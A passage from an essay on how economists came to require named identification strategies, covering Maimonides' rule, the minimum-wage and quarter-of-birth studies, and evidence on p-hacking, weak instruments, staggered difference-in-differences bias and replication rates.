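Some rules treat people differently on either side of a cutoff. In the late 1960s Israel set a maximum class size of 40, the limit that the medieval scholar Maimonides had given in the twelfth century. Angrist and Lavy (1999), in *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size*, used it to study test scores. If a school divides e pupils in a grade into equal classes and never exceeds the cap, its average class size is

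e ÷ (int((e − 1) ÷ 40) + 1)

where int( ) rounds down to a whole number. Forty pupils make one class of 40, but 41 make two classes averaging 20.5. Eighty pupils make two classes of 40, and 81 make three of 27.

The estimand is the average effect at the cutoff. The formula compares units just above the cutoff with units just below it:

(jump in average outcome at the cutoff) ÷ (jump in average treatment at the cutoff)

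When the rule fully determines the treatment, the denominator is 1. Israeli schools did not follow the rule exactly, and it explained about half the variation in class size. For example, schools with many disadvantaged pupils could get money to open an extra class before they reached 40 pupils. Directly comparing small and large classes would have mixed the effects of class size and disadvantage, so Angrist and Lavy used the class size predicted by the rule as an instrument for actual class size.

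The untestable assumption is that nothing else affecting test scores jumps at the same enrolment. It would fail if ambitious parents sought out schools with 41 pupils in a grade. Angrist and Lavy argued that this was difficult in Israel, because children had to attend their neighbourhood school and very few went to private ones. Readers expect three checks: whether pupils' backgrounds differ across the cutoff, whether suspiciously many schools sit just above it, and whether the estimate holds up using only schools closer to it. In Angrist and Lavy's data, fewer than a quarter of the classes were in schools within about five pupils of a cutoff, and their average characteristics were very similar to those of the full sample.

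In the 1991 tests, smaller classes substantially raised fifth-graders' scores in mathematics and reading and modestly raised fourth-graders' scores in reading. Third-graders showed little sign of an effect, but they took their tests a year later, after teachers had begun preparing pupils for them.

### What critics could attack

An author who names one of these designs also shows critics where it is most likely to fail. Ehrlich's critics had argued about logarithms and sample years, but a critic of Angrist and Krueger could go straight to the claim that birthdays affect wages only through schooling. In *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument*, Bound and Jaeger (1996) found that the link between quarter of birth and earnings was too strong for the school-leaving laws alone to explain. The objection is serious because the gap in schooling is only 0.1088 years. If being born early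 in the year lowered wages by 0.1 per cent for some other reason, dividing by that gap would raise the estimated return to a year of school by nearly one percentage point. Bound and Jaeger had already argued in 1995, with Regina Baker, that using many weak instruments biased some of Angrist and Krueger's estimates.

Economists who reuse a research design can also reuse its checks. Angrist and Pischke describe a study by Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen of schools in Chile, where class sizes fell sharply when enrollment passed a multiple of 45 pupils. Family backgrounds also changed considerably at these cutoffs, probably because most Chilean schools were private and wealthier families had both the means and a reason to choose schools just past a cutoff. Comparing schools on either side of a cutoff, which had looked sound in Israel, was therefore unreliable in Chile.

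Two decades after the original study, Angrist, Lavy and colleagues (2019), in *Maimonides Rule Redux*, ran the same checks on Israeli data from 2002 to 2011. More schools than expected had just enough pupils to earn an extra class, which suggested manipulation, so the researchers used pupils' birthdays to calculate what enrolment should have been without it. They found no effect of class size on achievement, with or without this correction. They concluded that manipulation was unlikely to explain either the earlier gains from smaller classes or the later lack of an effect. The design's answer for 1991 was defensible, but it did not hold for the next generation of pupils.

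Critics of the minimum-wage study challenged its data. Neumark and Wascher (1995), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, collected payroll records from 230 restaurants of the same four chains and concluded that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. They also found that changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payroll records, a sign of error in the survey. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, replied that trends in the payroll sample depended heavily on whether a firm reported weekly, fortnightly or monthly, possibly for seasonal reasons. Once they allowed for this, hours grew equally in the two states. Both sides accepted the comparison between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Much of their dispute was about how to count a restaurant's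 staff, which no identification strategy can settle.

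## Who made naming a strategy compulsory, and what did they gain?

By the mid-1990s, labour economists could disagree bitterly about a study, as they did about one on New Jersey's minimum wage, and still agree that it needed a defensible comparison. This expectation spread by custom rather than by written rule. The small group who started it had ties to a government office in Washington and a corner of a library at Princeton University. Other economists adopted it partly because it brought them attention, jobs and an audience outside universities. Most evidence about motives comes from the recollections of participants, nearly all of whom were on the winning side.

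### From the Labor Department to Princeton

In 1972 the US Department of Labor offered the economist Orley Ashenfelter a job running its Office of Evaluation, which had to find out whether programmes such as a controversial federal job-training scheme raised people's incomes. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls that the office linked the department's list of trainees to Social Security earnings records. It could then follow each trainee's pay before and after the course, which researchers had rarely been able to do.

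Ashenfelter compared the trainees' change in earnings with that of a random sample of workers, because the trainees had earned less even before the programme. He traces the difference-in-differences method in economics to this work. He liked the approach because an official could present the results without an elaborate explanation. He saw it as a clear way to display a complicated analysis and did not intend it to become a method in its own right.

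It soon ran into trouble, because trainees' earnings tended to drop sharply just before they enrolled. A man might normally earn $6,000 a year, earn $4,000 in the year before he enrols, and return to $6,000 even without training. If other workers' pay stays the same, the programme would appear to add $2,000 when the office measures his progress from the bad year, but nothing when it measures from the year before that. Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment would be both transparent and credible, and he argued for it at a conference in 1974. He remembers the proposal as very controversial.

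Ashenfelter returned to Princeton and its Industrial Relations Section, which had started in 1922 with money from John D. Rockefeller Jr. In *Experiments in Economics*, Jacobson (2022) describes a close-knit group in the university library, away from the rest of the economics department. Students had offices next to their professors and argued with them around the coffee machine. Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study began there when someone brought up a newspaper article over morning coffee.

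Ashenfelter's influence on the others is well documented. He and Card evaluated a later federal training scheme and found that different methods gave very different answers, so Ashenfelter steered their student LaLonde towards testing those methods. Angrist told the Richmond Fed that he met Ashenfelter when Oberlin College brought Ashenfelter in to examine his undergraduate thesis. Later, in a class at Princeton, Ashenfelter mentioned that epidemiologists had used the draft lottery to study the health effects of military service, and suggested that someone use it to study earnings. Angrist went to the library after class and began what became his dissertation, with Card as one of his advisers.

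Krueger had learned part of the approach before he arrived at Princeton in about 1987. He had studied with Richard Freeman, who had long urged labour economists to look for "natural experiments", by which he meant large shocks such as the Civil Rights Act. Krueger said in a joint interview with Card for the think tank Equitable Growth that he and Angrist had looked for something smaller that could pass for random, such as a date of birth. The phrase "research design" came from medicine. Krueger subscribed to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose abstracts typically had a sentence on the study's design. Card (2022), in *Design-Based Research in Empirical Microeconomics*, recalls noticing that few of his own papers had a design he could sum up in a sentence.

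### Who wanted this kind of work?

A style of research probably spreads only if more than one department values it. Panhans and Singleton (2017), in *The Empirical Economist's Toolkit*, a history of quasi-experimental methods, list "marketability" among the circumstances of the methods' rise, along with the 1980s crisis of confidence in econometrics. Card told Equitable Growth that LaLonde got "a pretty good job" and a lot of attention for his paper, and that Angrist's draft-lottery paper then got a lot of attention too. It looked to Card as if there was a market for such work, at least within labour economics.

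A model by George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat shows why a better method may still fail to catch on. In an example from Clancy's *How a field fixes itself*, unbiased evaluators would give tenure, a permanent university post, to 50 per cent of researchers trained in the new method and 30 per cent of those trained in the old one. But the actual evaluators favour candidates who share their own method, raising those candidates' chances by 30 per cent and cutting the others' by 30 per cent.

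| Evaluator's method | Old-method candidates who get tenure | New-method candidates who get tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 39% | 35% |
| New | 21% | 65% |

If 5 per cent of evaluators use the new method and each candidate gets an evaluator at random, new-method candidates succeed 36.5 per cent of the time and old-method candidates 38.1 per cent. The new method's share therefore shrinks in every generation, even though it is the better method. Its share grows only if it starts above about 8.3 per cent.

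Clancy thinks policymakers helped economists cross this threshold by acting as outside evaluators who preferred the new style. If one evaluation in ten in the example goes to such an outsider, new-method candidates now succeed 38 per cent of the time and old-method candidates 37.2 per cent, even when almost no evaluator within the field uses the new method. The new method can therefore spread even if it starts with very few users.

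The percentages are invented, so they show only that a modest outside audience could have been enough. Ashenfelter's years in Washington give this explanation less support than they seem to. He was himself the official who found his method attractive, and his office shrank over the following decade, before most economists had heard of a research design. Clancy also cites the Reagan administration's 1981 plan to cut the National Science Foundation's social science budget by 75 per cent, which forced economists to explain how their work was useful. But the work they promoted most was an experiment on ways to allocate a public good, which had little to do with natural experiments.

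Development economics offers better evidence that funders matter. According to research by the sociologists de Souza Leão and Eyal, which Clancy summarises, governments paid for a first wave of randomised trials in poorer countries from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Researchers in medicine, public health and other social sciences ran most of them. The wave subsided partly because governments found it hard to justify offering a benefit to only some citizens. The second wave relied on charities and philanthropists, who could not have afforded to help everyone anyway. By then economists had also become used to experiments, so the funders were not the only thing that had changed.

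### What did adopters gain?

They did not gain quick agreement. In an interview with Equitable Growth, Card described a market for the new work, and Krueger added that there had been resistance too. Several Nobel laureates criticized their minimum-wage study. One of them, James Buchanan, wrote that no self-respecting economist would claim that a higher minimum wage increases employment. Card and Krueger had hoped to test whether employers have some power to set wages, but Card thinks virtually nobody changed their mind about that when the study came out.

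The study did reach people who would never have read a more technical one. Ashenfelter described it as four numbers, employment before and after in each of two states. Jacobson reports that it helped persuade states and cities to raise their own minimum wages, although Congress did not raise the federal one in response. Other economists could also copy a simple design. Card's 1990 study of the Mariel boatlift, a sudden wave of Cuban migration to Miami, compared Miami with cities whose economies had previously followed a similar path. Within about a decade, economists had used the same basic design to study immigration in France, Portugal and Israel.

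Journals also gave more room to this kind of economist. In *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*, Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2019) find that applied microeconomics, which includes research on work, schooling, health and taxation, grew from 55–60 per cent of the papers in five leading journals in 2004 to about 75 per cent in 2019. Clancy describes research by Angrist and others showing that empirical papers received fewer citations than other economics papers until the mid-1990s, but that other social scientists now cite them more. These trends cover all empirical work, so they can't show how much of the reward went to papers with a good design.

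Economists may have supported the rule, even though it made their own papers harder to write, partly because it also constrained other researchers. In the New Jersey study, Card and Krueger had to fix their sample and questions before the minimum wage rose, so they could not adjust them once they knew the result. Card considers this perhaps the study's most compelling feature, and remarks that most people want other researchers' hands to be tied.

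### Seminars, editors and prizes

In 2010, Angrist and Pischke reported that economists at seminars routinely asked speakers, "What's your identification strategy?" This is the account of two enthusiasts, and the word counts they cite in support come from articles, not seminars. But such a question could plausibly enforce a norm, because anyone can ask it without knowing the speaker's topic, and a speaker without an answer is embarrassed in front of colleagues who may later review the paper or vote on a job offer.

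The case that editors imposed the requirement again rests mainly on Ashenfelter. In a passage that Clancy quotes, Panhans and Singleton write that he promoted quasi-experimental methods as editor of the *American Economic Review*, the profession's flagship journal, from 1985. The journal published LaLonde's test in 1986 and the minimum-wage study in 1994. To show that he or his referees made a defensible design a condition of publication, we would need their letters to authors, including those whose papers they rejected. Currie and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their finding that papers in leading journals were more likely than working papers to discuss the mechanism behind an effect. Editors might have chosen papers that already did so or pressed authors to add the discussion.

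The influence of prizes is easier to assess, because their dates are known. Card won the John Bates Clark medal, which goes to a leading American economist under 40, in 1995. Economists were still arguing over his minimum-wage study, and students could plausibly have learned from the medal which kind of work the profession valued. The Nobel prizes came much later. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won in 2019 for their experiments on reducing poverty. In 2021, half the prize went to Card for his empirical work and the other half to Angrist and Imbens for their work on methods, as Angrist explains in the Nobel interview *It's more fun to work with your friends*. By then the approach was already standard in applied microeconomics, so the Nobel prizes probably did more to confirm its status than to spread it.

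### Did data or teaching come first?

Chan and Márk note that labour economics was one of the first fields to have wide access to microdata, meaning records on individual people or firms. The anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s produced more of it, and from 1979 a large government survey made it fairly easy to study a single city such as Miami. Large samples mattered especially when a natural experiment changed people's behaviour only slightly. Angrist and Krueger needed a large census sample to detect the effect of birthdays on schooling with any confidence, and a few thousand men would not have been enough.

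Even so, Krueger suspected that people overrate the role of data, and the history partly supports him. Computers improved rapidly in the 1970s and early 1980s, but Angrist and Pischke found that economists mostly used the extra power for more elaborate calculations, not more credible ones. In the working papers that Currie and colleagues searched, references to administrative records, such as tax and benefit files, started to increase in the mid-1990s, when the share of papers discussing identification had already been rising for more than a decade. Readily available data made many of the new studies possible, but economists also had to want a different kind of study.

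Formal teaching seems to have come after the change. Card recalls that a labour economics class in the 1970s spent a huge amount of time on a paper's model and statistical method and ordinarily did not discuss its tables of results. At Princeton, students learned the new approach largely by working alongside people who used it, then taught it to their own students. Angus Deaton, another Princeton economist and Nobel laureate, once asked an audience of perhaps 1,000 economists which of them had been Card's students, and saw "a forest of arms".

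Written guides helped the approach spread beyond that network. Angrist and Pischke credit a 1995 survey by Bruce Meyer with introducing many applied economists to quasi-experimental methods that other social scientists had used for decades. Their own textbook appeared in 2009, almost 20 years after the studies that made the approach famous. Some years later, Krueger complained to Equitable Growth that economists still had to teach themselves many practical skills of empirical work, including survey design. There is little sign that doctoral courses started the norm, though they may well have made it last.

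### How far did the language spread?

Angrist and Pischke's count of design terms rose from 19 to 742, but it did not show how many papers lacked them. Currie and colleagues calculated proportions. They searched 10,324 applied microeconomics working papers, dated 1980 to mid-2018, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists, and 2,825 papers published in the five leading journals between 2004 and 2019.

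The share of papers that explicitly referred to identification rose from around 4 per cent to 50 per cent, in nearly a straight line. It did not jump after LaLonde's paper or any other famous study, which suggests that habits changed gradually. Difference-in-differences hardly appeared before 1990, but by the end of the period almost a quarter of the NBER papers mentioned it. References to instrumental variables, an older method, also grew throughout, and authors increasingly combined several methods in one paper.

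The most recent count covers many more papers. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) searched 31,500 NBER working papers and 12,300 articles from 11 leading economics and finance journals. In 2024, 63 per cent of the applied microeconomics papers mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50 per cent for identification, because an author can name a method without using the word "identification", or discuss identification without using any of the listed methods.

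All these counts measure vocabulary. Currie and colleagues wrote elaborate search rules to exclude irrelevant uses of "identification", adjusted them by trial and error, and trust the trends more than the levels. But the trends can also mislead when terminology changes. Ashenfelter published a difference-in-differences study in 1978 without calling it that, and the term first appears in Currie and colleagues' data in a 1984 working paper by Ashenfelter and Card. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from economists naming something they already did. The counts may also include papers that mention regression discontinuity only to cite someone else's study, and they don't measure how well a paper uses the method.

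The samples also cover NBER authors and contributors to leading journals, who are among the most prominent economists, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest of the profession. *The Credibility Revolution* (2025), a study of political science, suggests that this limitation matters, because it found design-based research concentrated in the top journals and among authors at highly ranked institutions.

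Goldsmith-Pinkham also found that applied researchers use the new vocabulary much more than many of those who study the methods mathematically, which bears on who drove the change. Applied researchers mostly talk about difference-in-differences and identification strategies, while papers in the *Journal of Econometrics*, a leading outlet for statistical theory, mostly concern flexible estimation methods and the behaviour of estimators in very large samples.

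### Why did industrial organisation go another way?

Whether mergers raise prices is a central question in industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete. Angrist and Pischke cite a 2009 review that found only about 20 studies comparing prices before and after real mergers, though they had expected a vast number.

Economists in this field usually simulate a merger. They first estimate how customers switch between products as prices change. They then assume a form of competition, for example that each firm sets its most profitable prices given what its rivals charge, and use this to infer the firms' costs. Finally, they calculate the prices that the merged firm and its rivals would charge. The first step has an identification problem, because prices both affect demand and respond to it. Researchers often use a product's price in other cities as an instrument for its local price. This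 fails if something the researcher has missed, such as a national advertising campaign, shifts demand in different cities at the same time.

Economists in this field therefore do name sources of variation, but their conclusions also depend on the model of competition. Angrist and Pischke object that this dependence makes it hard to see which features of the data produce the answer. They prefer studies such as Justine Hastings's analysis of the Californian petrol market, where ARCO took over the independent Thrifty stations. Before the takeover, prices at stations near a Thrifty moved in parallel with those at stations further away, but afterwards they rose sharply relative to them. Angrist and Pischke acknowledge that another team failed to reproduce the result with different data.

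Industrial organisation had a good reason for its choice, which Angrist and Pischke also recognise. Regulators must decide whether to allow a merger before it happens, when they cannot yet observe its effects. Pakes, in *Empirical Tools and Competition Analysis*, describes tools from the 1990s that have since become part of actual policy analysis. Like labour economics, the field had an audience in government, but its audience needed forecasts. In a history of treatment-effect methods, Lieli similarly argues that economists still need structural models, which explicitly describe how people and firms behave, to study policies unlike any in the available data.

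Angrist and Pischke cite studies that tested the simulations' forecasts against what happened after mergers, or against estimates from natural experiments. The simulations did poorly for air fares, motor oil, syrup and breakfast cereal, but one of three models came reasonably close for a new brand of toilet paper. Angrist and Pischke were arguing against the simulation approach, so their list may not be representative. References to structural models still rose in industrial organisation, while they fell in labour economics, according to Currie and colleagues. Both papers treat industrial organisation as part of microeconomics, so the average for applied microeconomics as a whole does not show its different path.

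### Why was macroeconomics slow?

Macroeconomists had a theoretical reason to distrust evidence from past policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do, so they may behave differently under a new rule. Suppose firms have learned to ignore occasional small rises in the money supply. They might still raise prices at once if the central bank announced an increase every year. A clean estimate of the effects of an earlier expansion would therefore not be enough to predict the effects of the new rule.

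Lucas hoped economists could instead estimate the preferences and technology behind people's decisions. Many macroeconomists turned to building model economies. They adjusted a model until it resembled the real economy in some important respects, then changed a tax rate or monetary rule in the model to see what happened. Angrist and Pischke reply that this method clarifies what a theory implies but gives no direct evidence that the effect exists in the real world.

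Some macroeconomists did look for natural experiments. In 1989 Christina and David Romer read the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings to find decisions that resembled experiments with monetary policy, and concluded that tightening had large and lasting effects on the economy. But a country has only one central bank and few such episodes to study, while a labour economist can sometimes compare thousands of workers whom a rule treats differently.

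By 2024, 39 per cent of papers in Goldsmith-Pinkham's category of macroeconomics and other fields mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, as did 47 per cent in finance. Applied microeconomics had reached those levels around 2008 to 2010. Most of the growth outside applied microeconomics came from difference-in-differences, while instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and experiments spread much less. This may be because difference-in-differences needs only a change that affects some firms or regions more than others, which is easier to find than a lottery or a sharp cutoff.

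The contrast suggests that the norm took hold most easily where researchers had many comparable cases, rules that treated those cases differently, and an audience that wanted to know what a past policy had done. Labour economics had all three. Industrial organisation had plenty of data, but its audience wanted predictions, and macroeconomics had few comparable cases. However, this is an observational comparison of a handful of fields that also differed in their leaders, training and attachment to theory, so it does not identify the cause.

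A field may also adopt only part of the norm, as political science has. According to *The Credibility Revolution*, survey experiments account for most of the growth in design-based work there. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly varies the wording or information that respondents see, and so doesn't need to wait for a useful law or lottery. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, remain rare, as do calculations of whether a study is large enough to detect the effect researchers are looking for.

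## Did the requirement make economics more reliable?

A good research design reduces M, Leamer's term for the uncertainty about bias, because the author has to explain why the groups are comparable. It doesn't reduce S, the sampling error, or stop a researcher from running a regression ten ways and reporting the version that looks best. Economists could therefore all name a design and still publish many wrong results. The ideal test would compare how well findings with and without a named design held up later, but most of the available evidence is about papers that already use an approved design.

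### Too many results just past the threshold

Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the true effect is zero. In large samples, this means the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. This threshold is a convention, so a complete and honest record of results should contain about as many estimates just below it as just above. A surplus just above suggests p-hacking, in which researchers, knowingly or not, adjust samples and control variables until a result becomes significant. It can also come from publication bias, when journals reject insignificant results or authors never submit them.

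*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) covers 21,740 tests from 684 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018. Every article used at least one of the four main designs.

| Measure | Instrumental variables | Difference-in-differences | Regression discontinuity | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant results compared with insignificant ones, ratios of 1.76 to 2.16 | 18% more | 25% more | 3% more | Fewer |
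| Results between 1.96 and 2.58, compared with the number expected | 30% more | 6.0% more | Fewer | 6.5% more |
| How many times likelier a significant result is to be published | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Brodeur and colleagues calculated the expected number in the second row by fitting a curve to ratios above 5, where researchers have little reason to p-hack, and extending it downwards. By this estimate, instrumental-variables papers are missing about 16 per cent of the insignificant results they should contain.

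Instrumental variables do worst on two of the three measures, but difference-in-differences does worst in the narrow band around 1.96. The evidence against instrumental variables is stronger. In a wider band, from 1.46 to 2.46, results from both methods were about 10 percentage points more likely to be significant than results from trials. Adjusting for field or journal left a gap of 7 to 8 points for instrumental variables. For difference-in-differences, the gap fell to about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

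An economist using instrumental variables has more choices, starting with the instrument. Brodeur and colleagues find much less bunching when the instrument is the lottery in a randomised trial. They suspect the problem is how researchers and journals treat the method, since the formula is the same in both cases.

Peer review made no visible difference to the bunching of results. Brodeur and colleagues found earlier working papers for 279 of the articles, and the results in those versions bunched in the same way. They also saw no improvement since 2005–2011, and the instrumental-variables papers looked somewhat worse in the later years.

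The study also reports that just-significant results outnumbered just-insignificant ones by only 10 per cent in economics, but by more than two to one in leading political science and sociology journals from the 1990s and 2000s. Attention to design may partly explain economists' better result, although the fields differ in many other ways.

### How many significant findings are false?

Bunching shows that something has distorted the published record, but not how many findings are wrong. The 5 per cent threshold doesn't show this either. *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?* (Lang, 2023) gives an example in which half of all tested effects are zero and a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A result exactly at the threshold of a one-sided test then has a 27 per cent chance of being false.

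To estimate the proportion in practice, Lang used 2,082 significant results from 663 articles. Most came from the journals and years that Brodeur and colleagues had covered, but he kept only the results the authors emphasised. His model assumes that some of the tested effects are exactly zero and that the rest follow a particular curve. Significant results from true zeros cluster just above 1.96 and quickly become rare at higher ratios, while results from real effects thin out more slowly. He could therefore estimate how many of the findings are false from how steeply the number of results falls as the ratio rises.

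| Version of the model | False among results at exactly 1.96 | False among all significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31% | 10% |
| Journals may also reject narrowly significant results | 77% | Not given |
| Published standard errors may be too small | 68% | 44% |
| Both (Lang's preferred version) | 65% | 41% |

The headline figure of 65 per cent is thus about twice what the basic model gives. Lang had good reason to go beyond the basic model, because its estimates changed when he dropped the weaker results, which should not happen if the model is right. But his preferred version depends heavily on the claim that the ratios of estimates to their standard errors vary 1.64 times as much as economists assume. If that is true, a test designed to wrongly reject a true zero 5 per cent of the time does so about 23 per cent of the time.

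Lang cites several studies showing that standard errors are often too small. But he infers the figure of 1.64 from the same curve he uses to count false findings, so a wrong assumption about the curve could distort both. When he used only one result per article, the figure fell to 1.35 and was no longer clearly different from 1, though the share of false results at the threshold hardly changed.

A much lower estimate comes from Replication Index's *Credibility in Economics*, a blog post that reanalyses about 168,000 estimates from 368 meta-analyses. It calculates that 27 per cent of tests would be significant if nobody selected results, and that at most about 14 per cent of significant results are false:

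(1 ÷ 0.27 − 1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The 0.05 in this formula is based on the assumption that tests have a 5 per cent error rate, which isn't true in Lang's preferred model. The data also cover topics popular enough for a meta-analysis and include studies regardless of their methods. Lang's 65 per cent is a reason to distrust a lone result near the threshold, but it isn't a measured error rate for economics.

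Lang believes that the credibility revolution improved published research. He also found little sign of p-hacking, and a slight shortage of results just above 1.96. His findings conflict less with those of Brodeur and colleagues than they seem to, because he discarded everything below 1.96 and pooled all the methods. His focus on main results probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Brodeur and colleagues looked only at the first results table in each article, the gap between instrumental variables and trials grew to 15 to 20 points.

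### Weak instruments

Angrist and Krueger's study of schooling had a fault unrelated to whether birthdays affect wages directly. Their simplest comparison, between men born early in the year and men born later, used one instrument, but in other versions they let the effect of birth quarter differ by year and state of birth, which gave them roughly 180.

The estimator first uses the instruments to predict each man's schooling, then relates wages to the prediction. With so many small groups, some will by chance contain unusually able men, who have both more schooling and higher pay. The predictions reflect these chance differences, which brings back the ability bias that the instruments were meant to remove. The fraction of the bias that returns is roughly 1 ÷ F, where F measures how strongly the instruments predict schooling. Nearly all of it returns when the instruments are pure noise, because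 F is then about 1, and about a tenth returns when F is 10.

In 1995, four years after the original study, Bound, Jaeger and Baker demonstrated the problem by replacing the men's real birth quarters with random ones. The regressions still gave plausible returns to schooling with fairly small standard errors. Readers could not have told from the usual tables that the instrument was meaningless.

Economists adopted the rule of thumb that F should exceed 10. Only two-thirds of the instrumental-variables papers that Brodeur and colleagues examined reported F. The 2,175 reported values bunched just above 10, much as the main results bunched just above 1.96, and papers with weaker instruments had more main results close to the significance thresholds. The bunching above 10 is some of the clearest evidence of ritual, because authors seem to have treated a diagnostic as a target. Brodeur and colleagues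 also cite Alwyn Young's re-examination of 31 published studies, in which more than half of the significant instrumental-variables results depended on one or two outlying observations or clusters.

### Policies that start at different times

Economists took much longer to find the other fault. They usually extend difference-in-differences to many places and periods with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which allows each place its own average level and each period a shift common to all places. Suppose two towns adopt the same policy, one in period 2 and the other in period 3.

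| Average outcome | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town (policy from period 2) | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Late town (policy from period 3) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Without the policy, both towns would have stayed at 10, so the parallel-trends assumption holds. The policy raises the early town's outcome by 1 in period 2 and by 4 in period 3, and the late town's by 1 in period 3. These three effects average 2, but the regression's estimate is −0.5.

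The estimate is the average of two comparisons:

- Periods 1 to 2, early town against late town: (11 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 1
- Periods 2 to 3, late town against early town: (11 − 10) − (14 − 11) = −2

The second comparison uses the early town as the control group even though it already has the policy. The early town's rise from 11 to 14 comes entirely from the policy's growing effect, but the regression treats it as an ordinary trend and subtracts it. In terms of the true effects, the estimate is

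(early town, period 2) − ½ × (early town, period 3) + ½ × (late town, period 3) = 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5

The early town's effect in period 3 has a negative weight, so the more the policy helps there, the worse it looks.

If the policy had the same effect in every town and period, the regression would estimate that effect correctly. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023) note in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* that effects almost always vary, but think a constant effect is still a good approximation in many cases. The example therefore shows that a published estimate could have the wrong sign, but it doesn't show that many do. Newer estimators avoid the problem by excluding places that already have the policy from the controls.

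Econometricians did not explain this problem clearly until the late 2010s, about 25 years after Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study. That study is unaffected because it had only two periods and one policy change. Thousands of economists had learned to ask whether trends were parallel, but asking this would not have revealed the problem in the example above, where the trends were parallel.

Still, the stated designs helped critics find both faults. Bound, Jaeger and Baker knew which variable to scramble because Angrist and Krueger had named birthdays as their source of variation. When an author says an estimate comes from states adopting a law in different years, a critic can list the comparisons and check which control states already had the law.

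Lang cites work by Jonathan Roth showing that even the standard check for parallel trends makes the usual standard errors invalid and researchers more likely to find a significant effect.

### Rules about data, code and plans

Coding mistakes and selective reporting have little to do with identification, so economists needed other rules to deal with them. The American Economic Association appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber, in 2018. A data editor enforces the journal's rules on sharing data and code, and checks before publication that an author's files produce the results in the paper.

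*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project led by the Institute for Replication, found that the share of papers with such files in 12 leading journals rose from 59 per cent in 2014 to nearly 90 per cent in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor in that period, much of the improvement came within a year. A wider survey by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, found that 78 per cent of its economics and political science journals required data sharing, code sharing or a reproducibility check in 2018. By mid-2025, 94 per cent did, compared with 43 per cent of journals in other social sciences.

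Other rules apply before the results exist. In 2013 the American Economic Association opened a registry where researchers can record a trial in advance, which makes it harder for a disappointing trial to go unnoticed. A pre-analysis plan also specifies the outcomes and regressions they will use. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel wrote one for their 2012 study of an aid programme in Sierra Leone. They showed that without the plan they could have picked outcomes to support either of two opposite conclusions about the programme's effect on local institutions.

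These rules suit trials better than natural experiments. An economist who studies an old law with public data can write a plan, but she can't easily prove that she wrote it before looking at the data. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Eva Vivalt which found that p-hacking declined after 2010 in trials of development programmes but changed little in other studies of such programmes. That fits the idea that registration and plans helped, though trials may have improved for other reasons too.

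### Checking published results in bulk

In April 2026 the journal *Nature* published four large projects that re-examined social science research. In these projects, a result is reproducible if the same data and analysis give the same answer, robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data agree, and replicable if new data agree. Miske and colleagues tested reproducibility, and the Institute for Replication's teams tested both reproducibility and robustness. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) had at least five independent analysts work on the data from each of 100 studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested published claims on data that the original researchers had not used.

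| Check | Sample | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 33 economics papers, 2009–2018 | 67% | Miske and colleagues |
| Same data, same analysis | 110 papers in economics and political science, 2022–2023 | 85% | *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* |
| Same data, other analyses | 2,368 reanalyses of significant economics estimates | 71% | *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* |
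| Same data, independent analysts | 504 reanalyses of 100 social science studies | 74% | Aczel and colleagues |
| New data | 24 economics papers, 2009–2018 | 42.5% | Tyner and colleagues |

The two reproducibility rates come from different kinds of samples. Miske and colleagues drew papers at random, and only 40 of the 102 economics papers had data available. The Institute for Replication studied journals that enforce data sharing, so its 85 per cent rate may be close to a best case.

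Even at those journals, its teams found coding errors in 26 per cent of the economics papers. Some were trivial, but the serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and a difference-in-differences regression with part of the interaction missing. The median reanalysed effect was 99 per cent of its original size, but statistical significance held up less well. Across both fields, 53 per cent of the published tests were significant, compared with 43 per cent of the reanalyses. The published results also clustered just above the significance threshold of 1.96, while the reanalyses did not. Papers from 2022 and 2023 evidently still had the problem that Brodeur and colleagues had found in earlier ones. More experienced teams also found fewer results robust, so the 71 per cent may be too high.

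A study's design seems to affect how robust its conclusions are. In the study by Aczel and colleagues, analysts reached the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments than for observational studies. Both researchers and the people who check their work have more decisions to make with observational data.

The replication rate of 42.5 per cent was the lowest of the six fields that Tyner and colleagues compared, but with only 24 papers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 62 per cent. The differences between fields were no larger than chance could produce, and the rate for all 164 papers was 49 per cent. Lang cites an earlier project in which 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics replicated. Nor is it obvious what rate to hope for. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a response to Tyner and colleagues, objects that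 nobody can call a rate low without first setting a target. (The 55 per cent counts individual claims instead of papers.)

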